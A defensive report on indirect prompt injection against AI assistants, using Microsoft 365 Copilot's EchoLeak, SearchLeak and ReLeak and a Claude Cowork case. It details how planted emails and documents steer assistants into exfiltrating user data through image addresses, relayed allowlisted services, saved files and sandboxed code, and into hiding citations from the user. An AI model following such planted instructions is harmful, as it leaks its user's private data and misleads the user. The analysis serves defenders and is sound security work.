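# Threat modelling for AI assistants that read a user's data and follow instructions in outside content

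## How an AI assistant with a user's access can be steered by outside text

Workplace AI assistants answer questions about a user's emails, files, calendar and chats. Many can also send messages, edit documents and fetch web pages. Each combines a large language model with software that searches the user's data and runs tools when the model calls them. The model is a program that generates text and follows instructions written in ordinary language. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a widely used example. Personal assistants that read a private mailbox or a bank account have much the same design.

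Much of what such an assistant reads comes from strangers, since anyone can send an email, publish a web page or file a support ticket. Text in this outside content can steer the assistant into sending private data to an attacker or giving its user a false answer. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Threat modelling is the practice of writing down what a system has to protect, who might attack it and how, and what defences it has. For an assistant that reads outside content, the threat model has to include attackers who never log in and need no software bug.

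### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks the assistant what a supplier wants changed in a contract. The model does not have the contract, so the software around it first runs a search. Microsoft's architecture guide for Copilot calls this step grounding. Copilot queries Microsoft Graph, the interface to an organisation's emails, chats and documents, and adds what it finds to the employee's question. According to Microsoft's support page on Copilot's sources, Copilot can also add web search results and any file, image or link the user attaches.

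The software then joins everything into one text: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the earlier conversation, the employee's question, the supplier's email and perhaps the draft contract. Microsoft (2025), in an account of its own defences, says the outside text is simply concatenated to the user's instruction. The model receives the result as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. Special marker tokens label each stretch as system text, user text or tool output, but these markers are part of the same sequence.

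The model uses that sequence to generate either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as search the mailbox again or open a file. The software runs the tool, appends the result to the sequence and runs the model again. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an agent as this loop, in which the results of the model's output are fed back to it as input. One question may require many passes through the loop, and each pass can bring in more outside text.

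Last, the interface displays the answer. If the answer contains the address of an image, the user's browser automatically contacts the server at that address to fetch it. The address can include data, so loading the image can send the contents of an email to a stranger's server. Microsoft notes that data can also leak through a link that the user clicks, a tool that writes to a public place, or a covert channel, where an outsider who can observe whether the assistant called a tool learns one bit of information from each call.

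### Why the model cannot reliably tell an instruction from data

Databases have had a similar problem for decades, known as SQL injection. If a website pasted a visitor's text straight into a database command, the database could run part of that text as a command. Programmers dealt with this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, which is why the UK's National Cyber Security Centre finds the comparison with SQL injection too reassuring. NIST traces many of the weaknesses in applications built on these models to the same lack of separation. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that text from every source gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens" before the model runs.

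Developers train models to follow text marked as user input and to use text marked as tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that the style of a text affected how four models represented it internally more than its marker did. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each marker and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activations alone. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the difference that the marker makes. They then took 200 real conversations, marked text written in the style of a user as tool output, and ran the classifier on it. If the marker had determined how the models represented the text, the score for "user" would have fallen to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88% across the four models, and the score for "tool" never passed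 20%.

The same score predicted whether attacks on an assistant succeeded. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an assistant upload a secret file while it summarised a web page. The success rate rose from 2% where the planted request scored lowest as "user" text to 70% where it scored highest. They probed mid-sized models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and leave open whether larger models distinguish the roles more clearly.

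Training does stop familiar attacks. In another test by Ye and colleagues, all but one of the models followed a plain planted command in at most 2% of trials. They attribute this to memorised attack patterns, and an experiment in *The Framing Gap* (2026) is consistent with that explanation. A model ignored ten classes of overt injection every time, but leaked the same data when the request read as part of the task, and with some wordings it did so every time. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues formally that no defence within the model can guarantee perfect prevention if instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing outside that representation enforces a separation.

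A model may refuse the great majority of planted instructions and still not be a reliable defence, because an attacker can reword and resend them with almost no effort. Willison notes that a filter which catches 95% of attacks would count as a failure in web security. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model generates. Better training and warnings in the system prompt are probabilistic.

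### Indirect injection, direct injection and jailbreaking

Willison coined the term prompt injection in September 2022 for a weakness that others were already discussing. He illustrates it with a translation app, an example he repeats in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025). The app adds the user's text to the developer's instruction to translate. If the user types a different instruction, the app may carry out that instruction instead.

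In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, whose typed text competes with the developer's. A jailbreak, as NIST defines it, also comes from the user, but it aims to get round restrictions on what the model may produce, such as a refusal to give dangerous advice. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who types nothing into the assistant. The third party needs only the ability to alter something the assistant will later read, which NIST calls resource control, and the person harmed is often the user.

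People still use the term "prompt injection" loosely. Willison (2024) complained that they kept writing it when they meant jailbreaking. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) separates the two terms but allows that a jailbreak can be a subclass of prompt injection, or its goal. The distinction matters when a document names a safeguard. The measures NIST lists against direct attacks include training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users and banning those who seem malicious. In an indirect attack there is no malicious user to ban, and the planted request may be as ordinary as forwarding an email. A test showing that a model resists jailbreaks is therefore poor evidence that an assistant built on it will ignore instructions in a supplier's message.

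Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker typed the prompts directly. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service (which then ran on GPT-4), code-completion engines and their own test applications. They found that Bing's browser sidebar would act on text in a web page even when that text was invisible to the person reading the page. They argued that processing retrieved text is like running a program written by a stranger.

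Greshake and colleagues classify malicious text by how it reaches the model and what it can do. An attacker can place it on a public page for a search to retrieve, send it by email, or trick the user into pasting it. The consequences include data theft, fraud, denial of service and the spread of the text from one mailbox to the next. They also include manipulated answers, where the assistant gives a false summary of a document or leaves out a source. Controls that monitor outgoing data can't detect this manipulation because no data leaves the organisation.

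### Everything the user could open

Microsoft's guide states that Copilot's access is always limited to the permissions of the signed-in user. An employee therefore cannot use the assistant to read files that are closed to that employee. The limit does much less against indirect prompt injection, because the attack runs inside the session of someone who has the permissions. In describing its defences, Microsoft acknowledges that such attacks rely on the application having the same access as the user.

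"User-accessible data" therefore has to mean everything the user could open. Answering the contract question takes one email and one document, but the employee may also be able to open ten years of correspondence, the personnel file of everyone on the team, and a salary spreadsheet that a colleague once shared with the whole company and forgot about. How much of this an attacker can reach in a single request depends on the design. If the software searches only once, before the model runs, the attacker can reach only what that search returned and the conversation so far. If the model can call a search tool after reading the planted text, the attacker can reach everything in the account.

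Few people could list everything their account can open. Microsoft warns administrators of SharePoint, its document-sharing service, that Copilot uses all the data a user has access to, including widely shared files that the user does not know about. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, attributes most of this oversharing to configuration. Sharing defaults include everyone, folder permissions come to differ from those of the surrounding site, and sites remain after their owners have left. Many of these files were already accessible before assistants arrived, but nobody came across them, whereas an assistant's search finds them in seconds.

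Most estimates of how much data organizations overshare come from companies that sell a remedy. Concentric AI, a data security vendor, calculated in 2025 that the average Microsoft 365 customer overshares 16% of its business-critical data, a figure the trade publication Petri reported in *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*. The number deserves some caution, but the problem persists. Microsoft's *New report on Everyone except external users* (2026) announced a tool for finding individual files that are open to an entire workforce.

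Administrators can reduce what an attacker could gain by tightening permissions or excluding whole sites from Copilot's reach, but neither step stops the attack. A finance director with correct permissions still has a lot of information worth stealing in their mailbox.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an assistant can lose data in this way. He asks whether one system has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text, image or data field that an outsider can write or alter) and an outbound channel (any feature that can send data out). If it has all three, an attacker can get the assistant to find the data and send it to them, which security people call exfiltration.

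A single mailbox tool can give an attacker everything needed to steal a user's data. In Willison's example, a stranger emails the assistant and asks it to forward the user's password-reset messages to an outside address, then delete them from the inbox. The mailbox holds the private data, the stranger's email is the untrusted content, and the send function is the outbound channel. Since April 2023, Willison has collected reports of real products with the same combination, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the flaw is known as EchoLeak. He writes that the vendors fixed nearly all of these flaws quickly, usually by closing the outbound channel. This blocks the theft, but the model remains as easy to steer as before.

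An attacker can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant can read the user's data, read outside content such as incoming mail, and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. Developers usually choose to block outbound channels, because an assistant that cannot read its user's data or incoming mail is of little use. However, it is hard to identify every outbound channel, since images, links, web requests and shared documents can all carry data out.

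The test covers only data theft, so it misses other harms such as false answers. Willison points out that if an assistant's tools can do damage without leaking data, exposure to malicious instructions may be enough to cause harm. An assistant that can delete files or make payments is therefore at risk even with every outbound channel shut. The Agents Rule of Two narrows this gap by counting changes to data as well as outside communication.

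### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into using its own on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy's 1988 paper, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

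Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct at first and became wrong when someone gave the compiler extra permission. He rejected the obvious patches, because a compiler that refused to write in its own directory would block legitimate requests, and a list of protected files would need updating whenever anyone added a file. In his analysis, the underlying problem was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using.

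An assistant that reads email is in a similar position, but its authority comes from the user, and the person with fewer privileges is the email's author, who did not run the assistant. When text planted in the email leads the assistant to call a tool, the mail server or file store checks the user's permission and finds it valid, just as Tymshare's operating system did.

Hardy's remedy was to have each caller hand over a capability, which both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler could then write debugging output with the user's right and statistics with its own. That works because a compiler has separate code for the two jobs. In an assistant, the same model produces the request to send an email whether the user's question or the stranger's text prompted it, so the request comes with no reliable record of whose wish it carries out. Software outside the model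 has to supply that record.

### What a threat model contains, and what the usual one leaves out

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did that well enough. The written answers consist of a description of the system and its data flows, a list of assets, a list of attackers with their abilities and routes, and the controls against each route. The description also shows the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust. A named person has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

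A team that models threats to an assistant as it would for a payroll system will probably list outside hackers, dishonest or careless employees, stolen passwords and software flaws. It will place trust boundaries at the network edge and the login page. If the supplier's email in the contract example contains a planted instruction to gather financial documents and send them out, every check in this model will still give the right answer.

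| Step | What the usual threat model checks | Result during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Is this a genuine user? | Yes, the employee is at the keyboard |
| Incoming email | Does it carry malware or a forged sender? | No, it is plain text from a real address |
| Retrieval | May this user open these files? | Yes, all of them |
| Model | Does the software have a flaw to patch? | No, the model follows instructions in its input, as its developers intended |
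| Tool call or display | May this user send email and load images? | Yes |

No component has malfunctioned, and no access broke a rule. The threat model lacks an attacker who has no account. Natanzi and Tang list this attacker as the "external-content adversary", someone who controls a web page, PDF, email or support ticket that the system may later retrieve. The threat model also lacks a trust boundary where outside text joins the user's question. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats prompt assembly as a security boundary, and advises teams to map every place where untrusted data enters and to regard each as high-risk by default.

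In the same guidance, Microsoft changes two habits that suit ordinary software better. It advises teams to begin by listing assets, including some that a database inventory omits, such as the integrity of the assistant's instructions and the user's ability to trust its answers. It also advises them to stop ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. A one-in-a-million event may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide, so Microsoft sets priorities by impact and uses likelihood to shape the response.

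Investigators have the same problem after an attack. In an ordinary access log, they will see that the employee's account opened the financial documents and sent a message, which is accurate but doesn't look unusual. To find the cause, they need a record of what text went into the prompt and where each piece came from. Microsoft recommends that teams keep this record.

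## Microsoft 365 Copilot: data theft by email, 2025 to 2026

Researchers have published three sets of attacks in which an outsider takes a company's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak in June 2025, SearchLeak in June 2026 and ReLeak in December 2026. The researchers all work for companies that sell security products, so they had something to gain from an alarming result. But Microsoft accepted that the flaws were real and fixed each one before the researchers published the details.

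EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It is a zero-click attack, which works while the victim uses the assistant normally, without their opening, clicking or approving anything. Aim Labs, the research team of the vendor Aim Security, discovered it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), by the team's head, explains how his colleagues built the attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), by two academics at George Washington University, later set out its threat model and matched each step to controls in NIST's catalogue.

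### The threat model for EchoLeak

The attacker in Reddy and Gujral's model wants sensitive information from an organisation's internal files or messages. The attacker can email an employee, but has no account or accomplice in the organisation and cannot question Copilot, which answers only signed-in employees.

The victim is an employee who has Copilot switched on and occasionally asks it for routine help, such as a summary of recent messages. Copilot can read every email and file that the employee can open. Three defences are meant to stop the attack: a classifier that screens incoming text for injected instructions, a filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that limits where the page may load images from. The organisation probably has a spam filter too, but Reddy and Gujral assume that it lets through the attacker's email, which is plain text with no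 attachment.

The attack also requires Copilot to retrieve the email when the employee asks a question. Many search systems convert passages and questions into points in a mathematical space, then retrieve the passages nearest to the question. A short email on one subject is close to few questions. Ravia's team did not know how Copilot's search worked but guessed that it was something like this, so they wrote a long email with sections on many everyday workplace subjects. In their tests, Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is hard to know how long a real attacker would have had to wait.

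According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat so far, whatever Copilot had fetched to answer the question, and details loaded at the start, such as the names of the user and the organisation. He calls this a complete compromise. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* describes EchoLeak more mildly, as able to take "limited data" and only "in certain conditions". The two accounts are compatible, because the planted text asked for the most sensitive item in the context and one web address can carry only a modest amount of text. But that item could be a password or the price in a takeover bid.

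### How the email got past each control

**The injection classifier.** Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA, and its XPIA classifiers are supposed to stop planted instructions before they reach the model. They work if planted instructions look different from normal correspondence. Ravia's team phrased theirs as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI. Business email consists largely of requests, so a classifier strict enough to block such a message would probably block a good deal of legitimate mail as well. Ravia considers detection difficult but not hopeless, and says that training a better classifier is hard because few good collections of real injections exist.

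**The redaction of links.** Copilot could not send an email on its own, so the attackers needed another way to get the data out. Their first idea was to have Copilot's answer include a link to their server, with the stolen text inside the address. Microsoft had designed Copilot to remove outside links from an answer before the user could click them, but the filter recognised only the most common way of writing a link. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, which also lets an author put the address in a separate place from the words the reader clicks. The filter missed links in this form, but the software that displayed the answer made them clickable, though at this stage the user still had to click the link for the attack to work.

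**Automatic image loading.** Browsers fetch images without asking the user, which is safe only if an attacker can't choose the address. Markdown's syntax for images is almost the same as for links, and the filter had the same gap for both. The attackers therefore had Copilot produce an image instead of a link, so the user no longer had to click.

**The browser's content policy.** The image still did not load, because the attackers' server was not on Copilot's allowlist of domains that images may come from. A web page can give the browser such a list as part of its content security policy. The list that Ravia published has 29 distinct entries, nearly all of them Microsoft's own domains, and some cover every address under a domain such as SharePoint, Teams or Bing. Microsoft assumed that a request to one of its own services would not be passed on to another server.

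Ravia's team searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They first found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to a site belonging to the attacker. They then found one in Microsoft Teams that needed no action from the victim. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address. The browser enforces the policy only on its own requests, so it could not block the request from Teams.

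Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have led a suspicious user back to the email. In the planted text, the attacker asked the reader never to refer to the email, giving compliance as the reason, and Copilot left the citation out. Reddy and Gujral point out that the user would have noticed at most a broken image.

Ravia proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for the central step, in which text from outside the organisation causes the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent. This is in effect another case of the confused deputy. Aim sells a product meant to detect such violations, so it has an interest in the new name. The idea is still sound, because it suggests a rule that software could enforce: a message from a stranger may supply facts for an answer but may not determine what happens to internal documents.

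Reddy and Gujral similarly recommend keeping outside email separate from internal documents in the prompt, labelling it, and instructing the model never to obey anything in the labelled part. The labels alone would give only partial protection, since they work only if the model follows that instruction.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its kind. Willison (2025) saw less novelty in it, describing it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products and as another example of the lethal trifecta. Its combination of features seems new. Earlier attacks generally needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or click on something, or could take only certain data. EchoLeak had none of those restrictions, in a product that already had several defences.

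### From report to fix

Aim Labs built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which had made initial repairs by April and completed the fix in May. Aim withheld the details until the fix was complete, as SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported. Microsoft published its advisory and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, because the fix was on Microsoft's servers.

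Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, so any organisation with Copilot was probably exposed until the fix. The fix took about four months, although Microsoft has since written that it "quickly released updates".

Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a real target, and Aim knew of no affected customer. A customer could not have checked this alone, because the browser contacted only Teams. The stolen text had to pass through Microsoft's relay, so any records Microsoft kept there would have included the outside addresses. Microsoft's statement therefore deserves more weight than a customer's would, though it did not publish the evidence behind it.

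### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

A year later, the data security company Varonis found a route that starts with a link sent to the victim, rather than with an email in Copilot's search results. In *SearchLeak* (2026), the attacker can send the link by email, Teams, WhatsApp or any other channel. It leads to a genuine Microsoft page, so tools that check for suspicious domains are unlikely to block it.

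The page is Copilot's enterprise search. It can take a query from the web address, which lets people share or bookmark a search. Copilot runs that query as a prompt as soon as the page opens, whereas an older search engine would only look for the words in it. When an employee clicks the link, Copilot carries out the attacker's instructions in the employee's session and with the employee's permissions. Varonis had found the same weakness in the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt, and was surprised that it still worked in a product with additional protections for businesses.

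This attack is hard to classify as either direct or indirect injection. As in an indirect attack, the attacker never interacts with the assistant directly, but the text arrives where the user's own question would normally be. A defence that labels emails and web pages as untrusted does not help, because the assistant does not receive the text as part of an email or web page.

The attackers' prompt had Copilot search the mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft had a defence against this too. Once Copilot had finished an answer, the software wrapped any web code in it so that the browser would display the code as text instead of running it. But Copilot shows its answer piece by piece as the model generates it, so the browser fetched the image before the wrapping took effect. This flaw, called a race condition, defeated the defence whenever the image came early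 enough in the answer.

The content policy was the last obstacle. Varonis bypassed it with Bing's image search, which accepts the address of a picture and fetches the picture to analyse it. Bing's servers played the same role in SearchLeak as the Teams service had in EchoLeak. Bing's domain was on the allowlist that Ravia had published a year earlier, and his account could have prompted readers to check which other approved services would fetch an address supplied by a stranger. Varonis now recommends that security teams check every domain on such a list for this behaviour.

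In the demonstration, Varonis stole the subject line of an email that contained a security code. A one-time code can be enough to take over an account. Varonis argues that the same method could reach message text, calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. SearchLeak was more powerful than EchoLeak in one respect, because the attacker chose what Copilot searched for and did not have to wait for the victim to ask about something valuable.

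*New attack turned Microsoft 365 Copilot into 1-click data theft tool* (Toulas, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, at the beginning of June 2026 and rated it critical, the company's highest rating. Varonis published its findings on 15 June. Its researchers noted that the race condition and the relay were both familiar kinds of web bug, and that the relay kind was more than a decade old. Only the first step, turning a web address into a prompt, was specific to AI. The attack needed all three steps, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any one of them.

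### ReLeak: three more exits

Cato Networks acquired Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced that the team had found three more zero-click chains in Copilot.

Each of the three chains begins much as EchoLeak did. An employee receives an email and leaves it unread. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions planted in it. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot followed instructions that looked like legitimate requests, but not blunt commands. Microsoft's XPIA protections stopped none of the three chains, which differ in how the data gets out.

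In the first, CVE-2026-124115, Copilot placed confidential text in the address of an image. When the browser loaded the image, Bing passed the request on to the attackers' server. In *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) notes the similarity to SearchLeak, which had needed at least one click.

The second, CVE-2026-124132, used a feature that lets Copilot create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint. The planted text made Copilot write a link into such a file, with stolen data in the address. Microsoft's servers then contacted that address while processing the stored file in the background, so the data leaked through a step that would not normally count as sending data out, saving a file to the company's own storage. In Cato's tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation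 had ended, even if nobody opened the file. Closing the chat would therefore not have stopped the request, and monitoring employees' browsers would not have revealed it.

The third and most direct, CVE-2026-78501, involved Copilot's code interpreter, which writes and runs Python programs to do calculations or draw charts. Cato's researchers got it to run code that sent confidential data straight to an outside server.

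That should have been impossible according to Microsoft's documentation, which states that the interpreter runs in isolated virtual machines, simulated computers that the system creates for each run and then destroys. Microsoft writes that these machines "don't allow any inbound or outbound traffic" and adds that the restriction prevents exfiltration by stopping code from contacting external servers. This is a deterministic control, and a customer could reasonably have copied Microsoft's sentence into a security document. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) tells developers that the documented block did not hold.

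Nearly all the public detail about this failure comes from Cato, directly or through the news site BleepingComputer, but there are good reasons to believe it. Microsoft issued a fix and rated the flaw critical, and its severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6. Another vendor, Rubrik Zero Labs, separately reported an escape from Copilot's network-isolated sandbox in 2026. Custom agents that companies build with Microsoft's tools can also use the interpreter, though Antipov reports no confirmation that the ReLeak flaws affected those agents.

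Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, between four and seven weeks later. It fixed the generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November, which took roughly three months or a little more. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the clearest account of the fixes. As with EchoLeak, Microsoft made the fixes on its side, and Cato knew of no real attack or affected customer when it published.

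Cato's researchers directed AI agents that generated test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. This is an adaptive attack, one that the attacker revises with knowledge of the defence, and automation makes it much less work to keep trying.

### What remained of the first threat model

| Chain | How the attacker's text reached Copilot | What the victim did | How the data got out | Fix |
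|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Asked an ordinary question | Image address, through Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link to Copilot's search page | Clicked the link | Image address, through Bing | Early June 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Email | Asked an ordinary question | Image address, through Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Email | Asked an ordinary question | Link in a saved file, through background processing | 11 November 2026 |
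| ReLeak, code | Email | Asked an ordinary question | Direct request from the code interpreter | 17 September 2026 |

Much of what Reddy and Gujral wrote about EchoLeak applies unchanged to ReLeak. The attacker is an outsider who has no account but can send an email, the goal is to get internal data, and the victim is someone doing normal work. Copilot has the victim's permissions. Anyone who had written this down in the summer of 2025 would have correctly identified the attacker and starting point of three attack chains that nobody had yet found.

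Other parts of Reddy and Gujral's analysis went out of date. Their attacker could not ask Copilot a question, but the attacker in SearchLeak could, by writing the question into a link. They described defences only as far as the browser, which was reasonable when data could leave only through something the browser displayed. In two of the ReLeak chains, the data left from Microsoft's servers, where the browser's policy does not apply. They also treated the attack as over once Copilot had answered, but the generated files leaked after the conversation had ended.

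New features account for much of this. An assistant that can create files and run code has more ways to send data out than one that can only write an answer. Faisal observes that each new ability in Copilot became another way for data to leave. A team that reviews its threat model once a year could therefore miss routes the vendor has added since the last review, even if the team hasn't changed any settings.

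After EchoLeak, Microsoft began removing embedded images and the less common form of link from outside content, according to Reddy and Gujral. It also reportedly gave customers options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. These changes addressed the ways EchoLeak got data out, but Copilot could still treat a stranger's request as part of its task.

The Bing route is harder to explain. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June 2026, but Cato's reports, which began on 29 July, included a theft through Bing. The June patch may have fixed the search link or the race condition without changing Bing's image service, or Cato may have found a different way through Bing. Microsoft had written in July 2025 that it looks for variants of reported flaws and tries to protect against the whole class, but on either explanation a close variant survived the first fix.

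### Microsoft's layers and Cato's verdict

Microsoft published that account of its defences a month after the EchoLeak disclosure. The account groups the defences by whether they prevent an injection, detect one or limit the damage.

To prevent attacks, Microsoft uses a system prompt that tells the model how to treat outside text. It has added a technique called Spotlighting, which alters the outside text so that the model can distinguish it from other text. The software can put a random marker before and after the text, insert a special character between all its words, or convert it into another encoding that the model can decode. The system prompt then tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text. To detect attacks, Microsoft uses Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages. Nakibly (2025), writing for Microsoft, says that when Copilot detects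 an attack, it blocks a malicious prompt from the user and ignores compromised instructions in retrieved data. All of these measures are probabilistic.

The third group of defences is supposed to make up for the failures of the first two. Microsoft writes that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". Administrators can keep sensitive files out of Copilot's reach with labels and data loss rules. Microsoft also blocks known ways of getting data out, such as the Markdown image leak that the researcher Johann Rehberger reported. Some actions require the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user must send it. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* also advises other developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to design for that. It lists drawbacks, including slower responses and legitimate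 actions blocked by mistake.

This strategy explains how the patches are designed. Microsoft counts a successful injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. If a researcher shows Copilot obeying a stranger's email and nothing leaks, there may be nothing to patch. If data does leak, blocking the route it took removes the impact.

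By Microsoft's own reasoning, the XPIA classifiers can be expected to fail, and their repeated failure should not matter much if the measures behind them hold. In all five chains, those measures failed too. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot lists human approval for actions that could send content out, and the removal of unnecessary outbound channels. The approval rule covers sending an email, but loading an image, saving a document and running a calculation can also move data, and the ReLeak attacks needed no approval for any of them. Microsoft had also hired an outside firm, Casaba Security, to test nine versions of Copilot, and says it resolved what the firm found.

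Cato says "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak, and the evidence supports this as a criticism of the underlying weakness. The same team used the same kind of email against the same product more than a year later, and it worked three times. However, Microsoft repaired every chain before publication, and neither EchoLeak nor ReLeak has a known victim. Cato also has a commercial interest in its verdict, since it sells protection for AI systems. The number of published flaws is not a very good measure of progress, because researchers were looking harder in 2026 and had AI agents to help them.

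Microsoft added two controls in 2026 that act earlier in the attack. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes both. The first is a filter that checks emails for prompt injections before they reach the mailbox and quarantines suspect messages as phishing. It was in public preview in July, with general release planned for early September, and is on by default for customers with the more expensive Plan 2 licence. Like the XPIA classifiers, it may miss an attack written as a polite request to a colleague. It also doesn't cover shared mailboxes that lack a licence. These often receive outside email, and Copilot can read the ones the user has access to, so Office 365 IT Pros advises companies to license them too.

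The second control is a data loss rule that stops Copilot from using external email in its answers. It does not depend on recognising an attack, and it also covers messages already in the mailbox. If an administrator had turned it on, it should have blocked the email route in EchoLeak and in all three ReLeak chains, however the attackers sent the data out. The rule would not have stopped SearchLeak, where the instructions came in a link, and it does not cover instructions planted in a web page or a shared document. It also makes Copilot less useful, because Copilot could not tell an employee what a supplier's email says about a contract.

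## Claude Cowork and Atlassian Rovo: outbound restrictions that still let data leave

In one of the ReLeak attacks, Copilot's code interpreter contacted an outside server even though Microsoft had documented that it could not. The outbound restrictions in Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Atlassian's Rovo blocked something, but less than an administrator would have assumed. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of other firms' AI products, published both findings in 2026.

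### Claude Cowork: one approved domain, many accounts

Claude Cowork is an assistant for office work. The user picks a folder on their computer, and Claude can read its files and process them by writing and running code. The code runs in a virtual machine that can contact only domains on an allowlist. Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, and PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days later.

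In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user connects a folder of property files and uploads a Word document found online. The document is disguised as a "skill", a file of reusable instructions for Claude, and contains hidden text in tiny white type. When the user asks for an analysis based on the skill, Claude reads the hidden text and runs a command that uploads the largest available file to Anthropic's servers. That file is a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork never asks the user to approve the upload.

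The virtual machine let the command through because its allowlist included the domain of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude. Cowork can't work without that API. Each request to the API includes a key that identifies the customer's account. The hidden text supplied the attacker's key, so the file went to the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it.

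PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, uploaded customer records in a separate test with a different planted document. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so its tests show that data could leave this way but not how often an attack would have worked.

An allowlist of domains limits which servers a program can contact, but not which customer's account receives the data, because all of a service's customers use the same domain. Cowork's outgoing requests passed through a proxy, which checked only whether the domain was on the list. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company's engineers had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now suggest treating each entry as permission to use every function the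 domain offers, which here included uploading files to any Anthropic account.

Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes the same weakness in several other products. Superhuman, an email application, allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. A form can store data from the web address used to open it, so an attacker could collect emails in their own form. The default allowlist in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, included a site where anyone can set up a page to log incoming requests. Salesforce approved a domain and then let its registration expire, and researchers who registered it received customer data from Salesforce's assistant. Checking what each approved service accepts from strangers would have exposed the problem in Superhuman and Antigravity, but Salesforce's list became unsafe only when someone else could register the domain.

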